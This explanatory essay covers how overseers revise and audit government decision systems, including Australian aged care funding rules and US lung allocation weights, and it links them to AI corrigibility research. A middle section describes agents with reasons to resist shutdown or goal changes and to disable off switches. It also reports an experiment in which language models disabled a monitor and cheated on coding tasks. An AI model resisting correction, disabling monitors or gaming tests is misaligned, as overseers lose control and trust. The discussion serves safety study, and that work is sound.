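# How human overseers can revise and audit automated decision systems built on complex models

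## What the systems are and what overseers are asked to do

Governments use software to make decisions that officials once made case by case, such as who receives care at home, whose benefit claim is investigated for fraud, or what grade a student leaves school with. An automated decision system consists of this software and the rules and staff around it, and it makes or largely determines decisions about many people. Its overseers are the people and bodies with authority to check or change it, from caseworkers to the legislature. Their job is to notice when the system goes wrong and correct it.

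### From answers to a funding level

In Australia, an older person who wants subsidised help at home first meets an assessor. Using a questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool, the assessor records how well the person walks, washes, cooks and manages money, whether those needs are already met, and what complicates matters, such as poor memory or the lack of a carer. Software then assigns a funding class. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026) describes this software as "a set of business rules" and says that the same clinical characteristics will always produce the same class.

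The criteria are set out in publicly available law. Under the Australian Government's *Aged Care Rules 2025* (2025), as made by the minister in September 2025, two scores matter most. The functional independence score runs from 0 to 48 and adds up the answers on daily function and a mobility test. The needs met score runs from 0 to 36 and adds up the answers to a recurring question, "Is the need being met?" A low score on either points to a higher class. The software also checks six groups of questions, on matters such as cognition, continence, frailty and the carer's situation, for "compounding factors" that make a person's case more complex than others with similar scores. These factors count towards the result only as significant or not significant.

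Thresholds then turn the scores into a funding class. Someone who scores 25 for independence and 25 for needs met, with no significant compounding factors, falls into class 4 of eight. That class is worth A$29,696 a year at the November 2025 rates in *What do Support at Home classifications mean?*, a guide from Mable, a company in the home care market. With significant compounding factors, the same scores lead to class 5 and A$39,697. If the assessor had recorded 24 for independence instead, the person without significant compounding factors would have skipped class 5 and landed in class 6, because scores of 24 and below fall in the lowest band of independence. Class 6 is worth A$48,114, so that one-point difference changes the person's funding by about A$18,400 a year.

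No official reviews the case again before the class takes legal effect. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing declares in its *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025) that it has automated these classification decisions. Human delegates still approve the services that go with them. The older person then receives a Notice of Decision. According to the department's *Support at Home program* (2025), the notice contains a summary of needs and goals, the class, the quarterly budget and a list of approved services. This description of the notice does not mention the scores or the thresholds.

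### Rules, statistics and models of welfare

Nothing in this chain learns from data while it runs. The health department insists that the tool is a rules-based algorithm and not artificial intelligence. Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* reports this position but argues that the problems of hidden workings, discretion and accountability arise either way. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy authority, likewise covers systems with and without AI.

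Other systems use statistics. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, adjusted students' grades with an algorithm that drew on their schools' past results. The Dutch government scored the fraud risk of families who claimed childcare benefit, and presented the scores as an objective replacement for officials' discretion. *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (O'Sullivan, 2026) recounts that the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families.

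An allocation model ranks or selects people, or competing uses, for a scarce resource. Examples include models that rank patients for a donor organ and the queue for Australian home care. In the home care queue, a person with a funding class still has to wait for the money, and a separate set of rules determines who waits longest. A person gets one point each for living alone, having a cognitive impairment, and being an Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander person, and more points for other circumstances. A case with five or more points is urgent, one with four is high priority, one with two or three is medium priority, and one with fewer is standard.

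A welfare model estimates how options affect people's well-being and combines the effects into one figure. Health economists build such models to judge new treatments. They estimate how much longer patients would live, and in what state of health, and express the gain in quality-adjusted life years, a unit in which a year in full health counts as one and a year in poor health counts as less. A public body can then compare the gain with the treatment's price. An allocation model may also use the figure, in which case an error in the estimated benefit can lead to errors in who gets treated.

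### What a model takes for granted

Someone who thinks a model is wrong has to work out what kind of fault it has, because different people have the knowledge and authority to fix different faults.

A value parameter is a number that expresses a judgement of what matters. The points for living alone and for cognitive impairment, one each, are at least partly value parameters. Data on what happens to people while they wait could inform the choice of these numbers, but data cannot determine whose claim on the next place is stronger. In Australia the minister decides this by signing the rules, and anyone who disagrees would have to win a political argument to change them.

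An empirical parameter estimates a fact, such as a survival rate, so data can show that it is wrong. In the aged care tool, these parameters estimate how much care a person with given answers will need. Critics in Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* complain that experts supplied the estimates by judgement. They know of no public evidence that anyone compared the estimates with the services people went on to need, or with how those people fared. Researchers with outcome records could make that comparison, and a minister's opinion would not affect the result.

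Structural assumptions are choices built into a model's form. In a welfare model, they include which outcomes count and over how many years. The Australian rules reduce six groups of questions to one yes or no, so a person just over the threshold for compounding factors is treated the same as a person far over it. The questionnaire also includes a question about upper body strength, but the answer does not count toward the independence score. These choices are easy to miss because there is often no number to look up and dispute. Changing one means rebuilding part of the model, which requires both its designers and whoever has the legal power to approve the result.

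Real parameters often combine an estimate with a policy choice. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing reports that it developed the algorithm on more than 22,000 assessments from a 2023 trial and refined it on more than 200,000 others. It says this work aimed to achieve the best outcomes for older people, meet the programme's policy intent and use taxpayers' money responsibly. The line between 24 and 25 may therefore be an estimate of where need rises, a limit on spending, or some of both. Unless somebody says which it is, a statistician could show that the line fits people's needs badly while an official defends it as a budget decision, and neither would be addressing the other's argument.

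Testing the facts also does not test the values. O'Sullivan argues that a fraud model could flag poor families at the same rate in every racial group, and so pass a common fairness test, while the mass surveillance of the poor remained wrong. That verdict on the policy is his own, in an opinion piece, but whether or not he is right, passing the test would not show that the policy is justified.

### Who the overseers are

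Much writing on oversight focuses on a single role, the operator. The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. In aged care, the closest match is the assessor, who is the caseworker in this system. Assessors see the person, the answers and the result. They influence the result mainly through the accuracy of what they enter, and can seldom change it directly. Since 29 June 2026, a delegate has been able to send a finalised assessment back to the assessor once to correct errors.

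The agency that runs the system sees all the cases together, along with the software and the complaints. It can rewrite the code and the staff guidance, and it advises the minister who makes the rules. It also remains responsible for the system. Australia's human rights and age discrimination commissioners insisted in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) that introducing technology does not lessen a public body's obligations.

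Outside auditors, such as audit offices and ombudsmen, see the records they ask for and can usually only make recommendations. An adviser may have even less power. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group in 2020 could not alter how the regulator applied its algorithm. A court sees one dispute, through the evidence the parties bring. It can set a decision aside or find the rule behind it unlawful, but it will not normally design a better model. The legislature has the widest power because it can rewrite the statute, but its members depend heavily on what officials tell them. At a Senate hearing reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, the independent senator David Pocock had to ask the department what the assessors were for if they could not depart from the algorithm's result.

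The person affected by a decision is also an overseer, one who knows the facts of the case best but sees the least of how the system works. They can't change anything directly, but their complaint or appeal can prompt the other overseers to act. The Hindustan Times article reports that about 800 older Australians had asked for a review under the new system, and that people often do not know the reasoning behind the score they want to contest.

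### Override, revision, audit and suspension

An override is a human decision that replaces the system's result in one case. Australian assessors may replace one class of ongoing home support with another in only one circumstance. Clients of a separate disability programme for older people can lose that programme's funding if they accept one of the eight funded classes, so the assessor may place those who prefer it in the basic support programme instead. Correcting a mistaken answer and rerunning the software is not an override, because the software still produces the result.

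A revision changes the system's rules, parameters or model for all later cases. If the minister raised the top of the lowest independence band from 24 to 26, anyone whom assessors later scored at 25 or 26 would move to a higher class. The procedure for returning a finalised assessment was an earlier revision, which changed the steps around the software but not the thresholds. Revisions suit recurring mistakes, because overriding each case leaves the mistake in place for the next applicant. An override is better for a single odd case, since a revision aimed at that case may disturb thousands of ordinary ones.

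An audit is a structured examination of the system against a stated standard, by its owner or by outsiders. It does not itself change the system, and its findings cover only what the standard covers. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal administration, examined the aged care system in 2026 and found the department's management of it unreasonable. According to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*, he did not measure whether the algorithm's results were clinically right, and he called for an independent evaluation of this. His report is therefore strong evidence about how the department ran the system, but only weak evidence about whether a given person belongs in class 4 or class 6.

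When overseers suspend a system, another procedure, called a fallback, takes over its decisions. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's algorithm gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Within days of the first results, the government abandoned the calculated grades and let the teachers' grades stand wherever they were higher. It could act that fast because schools had already submitted a grade for every student. An agency without a fallback would have to stop the service when it switched off the software, so it may hesitate to suspend a system even when it clearly has the power to.

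### Corrigibility and the main objection

Corrigibility is the property of accepting correction, including shutdown and changed goals, without resisting or undermining it. AI safety researchers coined the word for single artificial agents, which might have a reason to stop their operators from switching them off, since an agent that is off cannot finish its task. The word also fits governing systems as simple as a table of thresholds, which have no such reason, because the institutions using them can still make them hard to correct. The law may forbid staff to depart from a result, or nobody may have prepared a fallback. Proposals to give advanced AI wide authority over welfare or allocation would combine the agent problem with the institutional one. The aged care tool and the exam algorithm are far simpler, so they are much better evidence about the institutional problem than about how such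 an AI would behave.

Overseers can also fail because they don't understand a system's reasoning, which may be opaque or incomprehensible. Opaque reasoning is hidden or hard to extract, but people could follow it if someone showed it to them. The Australian scoring was partly opaque, and the department published some of its calculation rules only on 6 October 2026, as Social Mag reports. Incomprehensible reasoning is reasoning that people could not follow even with full access to it, which is more of a concern with large learned models than with nine rows of criteria. But people can fail to understand simple rules too. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, as finding that the department had not understood key parts of the legal framework it had created, and might still not understand them.

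The main objection to relying on human correction is that overseers may have full formal authority over a complex welfare or allocation model and still be unable to tell when it is wrong. They would then leave bad results in place and sometimes overturn good ones. Publishing the model would help only where opacity was the problem.

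## What corrigibility requires of a governing system

When AI safety researchers wrote their requirements for corrigibility, they had in mind an agent that pursues a goal and is capable enough to interfere with the people who would correct it. The requirements also apply to institutions, although institutions fail to meet them for other reasons.

### Why a goal gives an agent reason to resist

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. They set at least four requirements. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least tell the programmers about them. When it modifies itself or builds other agents, it must preserve the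 programmers' ability to correct it.

An ordinary goal can give a capable agent a reason to resist revision. For example, an agent might have the goal of minimising the average wait for home care. Its overseers realise that the average hides a few very long waits among the sickest people, and they want to give it a goal that accounts for severity. The agent evaluates this change by its present goal. An agent with the new goal would probably deliver a longer average wait, so the present agent has a reason to prevent the change, even if it understands that its designers meant something else. Shutdown may look even worse by the same measure. This argument assumes that the agent can compare the consequences of its options, including interference, but it does not assume a survival instinct.

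Soares and colleagues tried to remove the incentive in the simplest case, a shutdown button. They wanted an agent that pursues its normal goal until someone presses the button, then shuts down, and that gains nothing by preventing or causing the press. Any agents it builds should obey the button too. Rewarding the agent for shutting down does not achieve this. If the reward is lower than what the agent expects from carrying on, it gains by blocking the button, and if the reward is higher, it gains by getting people to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

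Soares and colleagues then examined a reward that always equals what the agent would expect to earn if nobody pressed the button. An agent with this reward will give up no value to change the chance of a press, but it will also give up none to make the software it builds respond to the button. It plans as though nobody will ever press the button. Suppose a coin toss brings 10 units of value on heads and nothing on tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. If the agent first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the only outcome without a press is heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10. Soares and colleagues left the problem open.

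### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts instead with a machine that tries to do what is good for a human but is uncertain what that is, so it treats the human's use of the off switch as evidence. The model assigns switching off a value of zero and gives the machine three options for a proposed action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

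Suppose a machine is considering an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and -10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 - 4 = 2. If the machine instead waits for an overseer who always judges correctly, the overseer will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, for a value of 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the machine gains 4 by leaving the overseer able to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a perfectly rational overseer, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

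Now suppose the overseer errs with probability *p*, whether the action is good or bad. The overseer allows the good action with probability 1 - *p*, which contributes 6(1 - *p*), and allows the bad one with probability *p*, which subtracts 4*p*. Waiting is worth 6 - 10*p*, which beats acting only when *p* is below 0.4. If the overseer guesses at random, so that *p* is 0.5, waiting is worth 1, half the value of acting.

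The tolerance for error shrinks as the machine becomes more confident:

| Machine's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect overseer | Overseer error rate below which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

When the stakes are equal on both sides, the machine defers only while it estimates that the overseer is less likely to be wrong about the action than it is. If it is completely certain, it defers only to an overseer who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, with fallible humans, a machine without uncertainty will disable its off switch. But a very uncertain machine consults the overseer so often that it is of little use, a trade-off that *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) identifies in the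 original results.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool, where offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible. A machine's calculation may treat an official who oversees a complex welfare model like the toddler. Deference that rests on the overseer's competence is therefore weakest where checking is hard. It is also least reliable when the machine has high confidence in a wrong answer, because that confidence leads it to treat the overseer's objection as a mistake. The paper uses a more optimistic model of human error, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. In an allocation model, however, a large error can be as hard to notice as a small one if it is spread thinly over many people.

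*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024) shows that when a machine and a human have different information, the machine sometimes avoids shutdown in optimal play, even if the human is perfectly rational. Suppose the machine has data showing that an alarming action is worth +10, but the overseer sees only the alarm and would rationally stop it. Waiting for the overseer's decision then yields 0, while acting yields 10. More communication never lowers the payoff the two can expect together, but a limited channel can make the machine defer less than it would with no channel. Partial disclosure to overseers can therefore improve results while weakening their control.

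Soares and colleagues had already objected to relying on uncertainty. They warned that an agent unsure what satisfies people might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist when people try to turn it off to stop the drugging. Being unsure of the answer doesn't make the agent accept corrections to how it looks for one. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed another basis for deference in his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*. An agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences would turn off because the overseer wants it to, without first judging whether the overseer is right. Christiano argues that a rough model of people is enough to predict that they want the off button to work and don't want to be lied to. He grants that such a learned preference can still fail in unfamiliar conditions.

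### From an agent to an institution

A governing system consists of a model, the agency that runs it, the law that authorises it, the people who depend on its decisions, and often a vendor. Each requirement of corrigibility concerns how these parts are arranged.

Whether a governing system tolerates correction depends on who may stop or change it, and whether they could do so in practice. The arrangements around a system can prevent correction even if nobody wants them to. In aged care, the minister can rewrite the rules, but the assessor who sees a mistaken classification can seldom replace it. The contract may let the vendor charge for every change, or the budget may no longer pay for the staff who used to make the decisions. Overseers also have reason to be cautious about stopping the system suddenly, because that would first hurt the people who rely on its payments.

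In a governing system, the ban on deception becomes a question of who controls what the overseers know. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility as following a human's instructions without inappropriately influencing that human. An agency that runs the software, keeps the records and briefs the minister has a great deal of influence over the minister even when every official is honest, and a vendor may have more. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes COMPAS, a proprietary tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. A statistician with access could have assessed its method, but the developer claimed it as a trade secret, so the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify it when ruling on the tool's use in sentencing in 2016.

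Software will not report a broken safeguard unless somebody builds it to do so. Applicants can have a formal right of review without knowing the reasoning they would have to contest. Someone must therefore be responsible for testing the complaint route, the logs and the stop procedure, and for telling the overseers when one of them stops working. According to Rost, there is no systematic procedure for reporting or investigating errors in sentencing tools.

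The last of the four requirements is that overseers' corrections, records and powers survive a change of system. Retraining a model on new data can undo a correction, and a replacement from another vendor may lack the records that an earlier audit secured. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had authorised more than 1,250 AI-enabled medical devices by early 2025, uses a procedure called a predetermined change control plan for devices that evolve after deployment. A government that buys an allocation model could likewise require every new version to preserve its power to correct the model.

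In their work on the shutdown problem, Soares and colleagues did not want the agent to gain from its own shutdown. The same concern applies to institutions, because an agency that saves money while a benefit system is suspended has a reason to leave it suspended. The body that can suspend a system should therefore not benefit from the fallback.

### When overseers disagree

The 2015 requirements refer to "the programmers" as if they always agreed, but a government's overseers often don't. A minister may order a stricter threshold while a court orders the agency to pay and an auditor recommends suspension. A system that accepts every correction would follow whichever instruction came last, or whichever came from the person with access to the code.

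The voting rule for stopping a system strongly affects which mistakes its overseers make. Suppose three overseers each notice a real fault 80 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm about a sound system 10 per cent of the time, independently. If any one of them can stop the system, they will stop a faulty one 99 per cent of the time, but also a sound one 27 per cent of the time. If all three must agree, they will almost never stop a sound system, but will catch only 51 per cent of real faults. If two must agree, they will catch 90 per cent of real faults and stop a sound system 3 per cent of the time. The best rule depends on which mistake does more harm, and that depends partly on the fallback. If staff can take over with little harm, any one overseer might reasonably have the power to pause the system. A permanent change to its goals or value parameters affects everyone and has no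 such fallback, which is a reason to require agreement.

Some disputes are about authority more than facts, and counting votes will not settle them. In the comments on Christiano's *Corrigibility*, a reader raised the case of an AI that enforces a treaty between two parties. The AI cannot be corrigible by either party, because that party could then cancel its own commitment. Someone replied that the AI could answer to a judiciary, which need not be quick or cheap enough to enforce the treaty itself, but admitted that the same questions would arise about how to construct the judiciary. A system that allocates resources between regions or generations would have the same difficulty. The law can at least specify in advance which body prevails on each kind of question, and what the system does until that body decides.

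### Six dimensions and a shared weakness

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, puts corrigibility among six conditions that an artificial agent in a governing role would have to meet:

- Legitimacy: the people bound by its decisions can assess the reasons for them.
- Accountability: its conduct is visible, it must justify that conduct to a competent body, and that body can impose consequences.
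- Corrigibility: identifiable human institutions can correct it or shut it down, without needing abilities greater than their own.
- Non-domination: the people affected can contest what it does, so that it has no uncontrolled power to interfere with them.
- Subsidiarity: it has authority only where lower levels of government demonstrably cannot do the job, and its remit does not creep outwards.
- Institutional resilience: when it fails, the damage stays limited and the rest of government carries on.

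Two of Rost's cases show how such conditions work among humans. Legislators know less about monetary policy than the central banks they oversee, but they have staff economists, can see whether inflation is on target, can question the bank's leaders, and have a say in who replaces them. A bank that publishes little may still have to answer to a committee, so one check can be weak without weakening the others. In the second case, a Roman dictator held full authority in an emergency, but for at most six months and only to preserve the existing constitution. In 458 BC Cincinnatus ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once. According to Rost, the arrangement worked because the dictator had only a limited advantage in ability, the community expected him to step down, and he faced credible consequences if he did not.

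He then imagines a superintelligent system with constitutionally limited authority, and finds failures on four dimensions that would persist in any version of it. He also argues that checks which used to be independent would begin to fail together. Citizens must be able to evaluate the system to assess its reasons, as must an oversight body to assess its performance and affected people to know what to contest. If humans lose that ability, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all fail. In the example of the three overseers, if all three rely on one report, every voting rule catches 80 per cent of faults with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, so three overseers do no better than one.

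Part of this claim is true by definition, because Rost describes the three conditions so that each requires evaluation and therefore fails when evaluation fails. He also answers a related objection, that using a framework built from democratic theory guaranteed a negative judgment of a superintelligent ruler, by pointing out that existing institutions get mixed results under the same framework. This is a fair reply to that objection, but it does not show how often real checks share a weakness.

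Rost's companion paper offers some evidence. He rates sentencing tools as adequate on corrigibility, subsidiarity and resilience, but finds strain on legitimacy, accountability and non-domination, the three conditions he expects to fail together. Yet the tool in question predicts reoffending only marginally better than untrained volunteers, and a trade secret, rather than a large gap in ability, blocked its evaluation. Authorities could also still correct the use of such tools after losing the ability to understand them. The Wisconsin court forbade judges to treat the score as decisive, and several jurisdictions restricted or withdrew such tools. Rost rates the FDA's regime, which deals with somewhat more capable systems, as adequate on legitimacy and strong on accountability. These are one analyst's ratings under his own framework, and he acknowledges that the six arrangements he compares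 cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions.

The Australian case fits the same pattern, since the Ombudsman could fault the department's management without judging the algorithm's results. Checks on the merits of a decision therefore share a weakness, and a designer should ask whether any two overseers depend on the same data or the same expert. Other checks, such as a six-month term, a spending cap or a compulsory vote on renewal, require no judgement on the merits. A six-month term, for example, requires only someone who can enforce the end date. These checks don't distinguish good allocations from bad ones, but they limit how long a bad one can last unnoticed.

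### What recent formal proposals guarantee

Researchers have since proposed mathematical solutions to the 2015 problem. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no single reward score can secure all five shutdown conditions across a broad class of environments. It then replaces the single score with five, listed here from most to least heavily weighted: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss in deference. In a one-round game, the best policy for such an agent is always to wait for approval, whatever it thinks of the overseer's competence. This removes the dependence on perceived competence that made deference fail in the off-switch game.

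The guarantee requires the agent to learn the five scores accurately, so someone must be able to measure truthfulness and irreversible effects. The result that people benefit also assumes that the overseer switches the agent off whenever the available evidence suggests that shutdown is better, and that shutting it down does no harm. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so an agent can defer perfectly and still leave people worse off if its overseer approves bad actions.

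Nayebi's extension to many rounds is narrow because it requires wide safety margins. Under the stated conditions, the agent must value a reward one round later at less than a ninth of the same reward now. The bound on failure also loosens quickly. If the agent values each later round at a tenth of the one before, the bound multiplies the learning errors by about 1.1 billion over ten rounds. He also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent, such as one altered by an attacker, will ever violate corrigibility, although checking a limited number of steps remains feasible.

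Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, rewrites an agent's existing goal. Suppose the agent's direct route to a target is worth 10 if it refuses any shutdown request on the way and 4 if it accepts them, while a detour to disable the requests is worth 8. Under the original goal, refusing scores highest. The transformed goal scores every route as if the agent had refused, then adds a small bonus of 0.1 for accepting. The direct route with acceptance now scores 10.1, the highest of all. Because the agent is judged on one action at a time, it gains nothing later from having kept its goal. Hudson proves that the method works for nearly any goal that does not include its own preservation, with no loss of performance until an update arrives.

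The proof of equal performance assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions in the same way whatever the agent's goal. The method discourages interference only if interfering has some downside for the agent, and the version that covers newly built agents requires knowing in advance which actions would create incorrigible ones. Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using instructions alone. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected that they intended to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, the models did so 73 per cent of the time. When the instructions described the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1 per cent of the time. They still cheated in about 92 per cent of cases, and the monitor caught nearly all of the cheating. The models were easier to correct but behaved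 no better, so a governing system with the same result would depend entirely on whoever reads the monitor's reports.

### Obeying bad correctors

A system that accepts correction also accepts it from people who should not be giving it. Soares and colleagues define corrigibility by what a system's creators regard as a correction, and those creators may be mistaken or corrupt. Hudson concedes that his method would let someone redirect a broadly beneficial AI to serve narrow private interests, and says society must be careful about who may use the update channels and for what. Automation makes the problem worse because software applies a new threshold to everyone overnight. Without it, a minister who wants to cut off an unpopular group usually needs many officials to carry out the order, and some of them may refuse, delay or tell a journalist.

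A governing system can guard against improper corrections by accepting changes only through channels that the law designates and recording each change where other overseers can see it. People can check whether these rules were followed, for example by confirming that the right bodies signed. This safeguard is easier to defend than having the system judge for itself which corrections are improper, because overseers could not fix an error in that judgement if the system treated the attempt as improper too. For an AI whose values nobody can verify, that seems a worse risk than accepting an improper correction. However, the safeguard offers no protection against a government that controls all of the designated bodies. The case for corrigibility is therefore weaker where courts and elections are weak, and giving a highly obedient system wide authority there could make matters worse.

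Capture can also happen slowly. If only the vendor understands the model, officials may come to approve whatever revision the vendor recommends, and their formal power to correct the system then serves the vendor's interests. Rost describes a related drift in which legislatures, impressed by a system's results, hand it one new area after another. Each transfer is democratic, but together they leave less and less outside the system's remit. An independent technical staff and compulsory renewal would slow both processes, though governments may be reluctant to take on that burden while the system appears to work.

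### Existing institutions as models

Human institutions are the only working examples of powerful bodies that accept correction, and the better ones do so routinely. A central bank can pursue stable prices within the law for decades while elected politicians keep the power to change its mandate. Most safety researchers would count it as a major success if an AI with comparable power behaved as well. Institutions can accept correction even though their members are imperfect. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) makes the general point that institutions cannot eliminate self-interest and can only make misconduct detectable, correctable and damaging to those who commit it.

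The record is less reassuring on closer inspection. Rost observes that emergency powers have tended to expand and persist when the conditions that restrained the Roman dictator weakened. Formal checks can also appear more effective than they are. In 2012 twelve national parliaments in the European Union objected to a draft regulation on collective action, enough to force a review for the first time, and the European Commission withdrew it. But the Commission said it withdrew the draft because member governments didn't support it, and the procedure would have allowed it to proceed. The record is also hard to apply to machines. The dictator and the central banker live among those they govern, care about their reputations and can lose their posts, while an AI system may have no equivalent restraints and could have a much larger advantage in ability.

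In some respects, software is easier to correct than an institution such as a central bank. Overseers can run a copy of a model through a thousand simulated crises, or restore last year's version after a bad change, provided that they have the code and data and someone still knows how to run the old version. Nobody can do either with a central bank. But the contracts, habits and dependence that grow up around a model are as hard to reverse as those of any other institution.

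## Publishing the parameters and changing them

To correct a model, an overseer must find the parameter that led to the result they object to and have some idea of what changing it will do. Both are easiest when the model is a short published formula.

### Two candidates and one weight

Suppose an allocation model compares two patients for one organ, scoring each from 0 to 1 on urgency and on expected benefit. Patient A scores 0.9 on urgency and 0.4 on benefit, and patient B scores 0.5 and 0.9. If urgency has weight *w* and benefit has weight 1 - *w*, A's total is 0.4 + 0.5*w* and B's total is 0.9 - 0.4*w*. The totals are equal when *w* is about 0.56. B gets the organ with equal weights, by 0.70 to 0.65, but raising the urgency weight to 0.6 gives it to A, by 0.70 to 0.66.

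An overseer who can see the weight knows what the decision depends on. A doctor who thinks the model underestimates A's benefit is disputing an empirical parameter. If A's benefit is really 0.5, the tipping point falls from 0.56 to 0.5. An official might instead dispute the weight, which is a value parameter, because they think sicker patients should come first.

### How the United States ranks lung patients

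The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the US rules for sharing organs from deceased donors. Since 9 March 2023 it has ranked lung patients with a formula of this type, called the composite allocation score. The formula rates each patient from 0 to 100 on nine attributes, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results, for a maximum of 100 points. The patient with the most points gets the first offer. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) sets out the original weights, and *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (OPTN, 2025) gives the weights that replaced them in May 2026.

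| Attribute | What earns more points | Weight from March 2023 | Weight from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list survival | Fewer days of expected life in the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Post-transplant survival | More days of expected life in the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type | Fewer compatible donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Immune sensitisation | Antibodies that rule out more donors | 5 | 4.72 |
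| Height | Fewer donors of a suitable size | 5 | 4.72 |
| Childhood | Joining the list before the age of 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Living donation | Having donated an organ in the past | 5 | 4.72 |
| Travel and proximity (two attributes until 2026) | A hospital closer to the donor | 10 | 15 |

The rating scales matter as much as the weights. The original formula gave 25 × (25^(1 - *d*/365) - 1)/24 points for urgency, where *d* is the number of days a patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant. A patient with 180 days received about 4.3 points, and one with 30 days received about 18.9. OPTN's lung committee chose this steep curve for fairness. Someone who can wait four days loses a quarter of their remaining chance each day, while someone who can wait 100 days loses 1 per cent. For survival after a transplant, the committee used a straight line because every extra day adds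 equally to the total benefit.

### How the committee chose the weights

The system that the score replaced had no explicit weights. It sorted patients into 36 classes, mostly by distance, blood type and age, and ranked them within each class. Researchers worked out which weights would best reproduce its rankings for adult donors. Proximity to the donor accounted for 81 per cent of the total weight, medical priority for 10 per cent, blood type for 5 and the patient's age for 4.

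The committee then ran an online exercise in which 196 volunteers, including patients and transplant professionals, compared the attributes in pairs to show which mattered more to them. They favoured equal weights for survival before and after a transplant, at about a quarter of the score each, with 20 per cent for children and only 10 per cent for efficient placement. OPTN reached the volunteers largely through transplant organisations, so their answers are weak evidence of what the wider public would choose.

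The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), a federal contractor that analyses transplant data, simulated the effects of different weights in ten scenarios over two rounds. In the second round it predicted 435 waiting list deaths under the old system and 260 under the weights that the committee eventually adopted. It predicted 231 if urgency had twice the weight of post-transplant survival. The committee instead weighted the two equally because this gave the best predicted survival when deaths before and after transplant were counted together. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also used machine learning to explore the trade-offs, but the committee still adopted a short table that people could read and argue about.

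Miller and Alcorn give a reason for each weight. For example, the participants wanted about 12 per cent for people who had once donated an organ, but the committee chose 5 per cent because a higher weight would have taken points from something else and past donors very rarely need a lung. The simulations showed little further gain for children above a weight of 20 per cent.

### The blood type error

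Patients with blood type O can normally receive lungs only from type O donors, but patients of any blood type can receive those lungs. The old system protected type O patients by generally offering lungs first to patients with the donor's blood type. The new score replaced that rule with points based on the share of donors a patient could not accept.

*Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) explains how little protection this gave type O patients. About half of donors are incompatible with a type O patient, but a steep curve converted that half into a rating of only 9.1 out of 100, which earned 0.455 of the 5 available points. Type A patients received 0.0455. A type O patient therefore scored 0.41 points higher on a 100-point scale than an otherwise identical type A patient, while the two competed for the only lungs the type O patient could use.

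The committee had considered giving blood type more weight but decided against it because transplant rates for type O patients rose in every simulated scenario. It did add transplant counts by blood type to its monitoring plan. The first monitoring report, in July 2023, showed that type O patients received 276 transplants in the three months after the change, down from 308 in the three months before, while transplants rose for every other blood type. Type O patients made up about half of the waiting list, but their share of transplants fell from 45.8 to 35.4 per cent. The share of type O lungs that went to type O patients fell from 86.3 to 67.5 per cent.

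SRTR staff then found that their simulation had mistakenly allowed patients to receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so many of the predicted type O transplants could not have happened.

Analysts tested eleven new rating scales, and the committee considered six of them. It chose one that gives 5 points to type O, 2.2382 to type B, 0.3032 to type A and none to type AB. A straight-line version would also have given type O 5 points, but it would have raised the median distance between donor and recipient hospitals to an estimated 467 nautical miles, compared with 409 for the chosen scale. The committee also rejected two options based on the urgency of recent transplant recipients, because it would have had to keep updating them. After a two-week public comment period, the board approved the change on 22 September 2023 (OPTN, 2023). It took effect five days later, 76 days after the monitoring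 report.

### What the correction achieved

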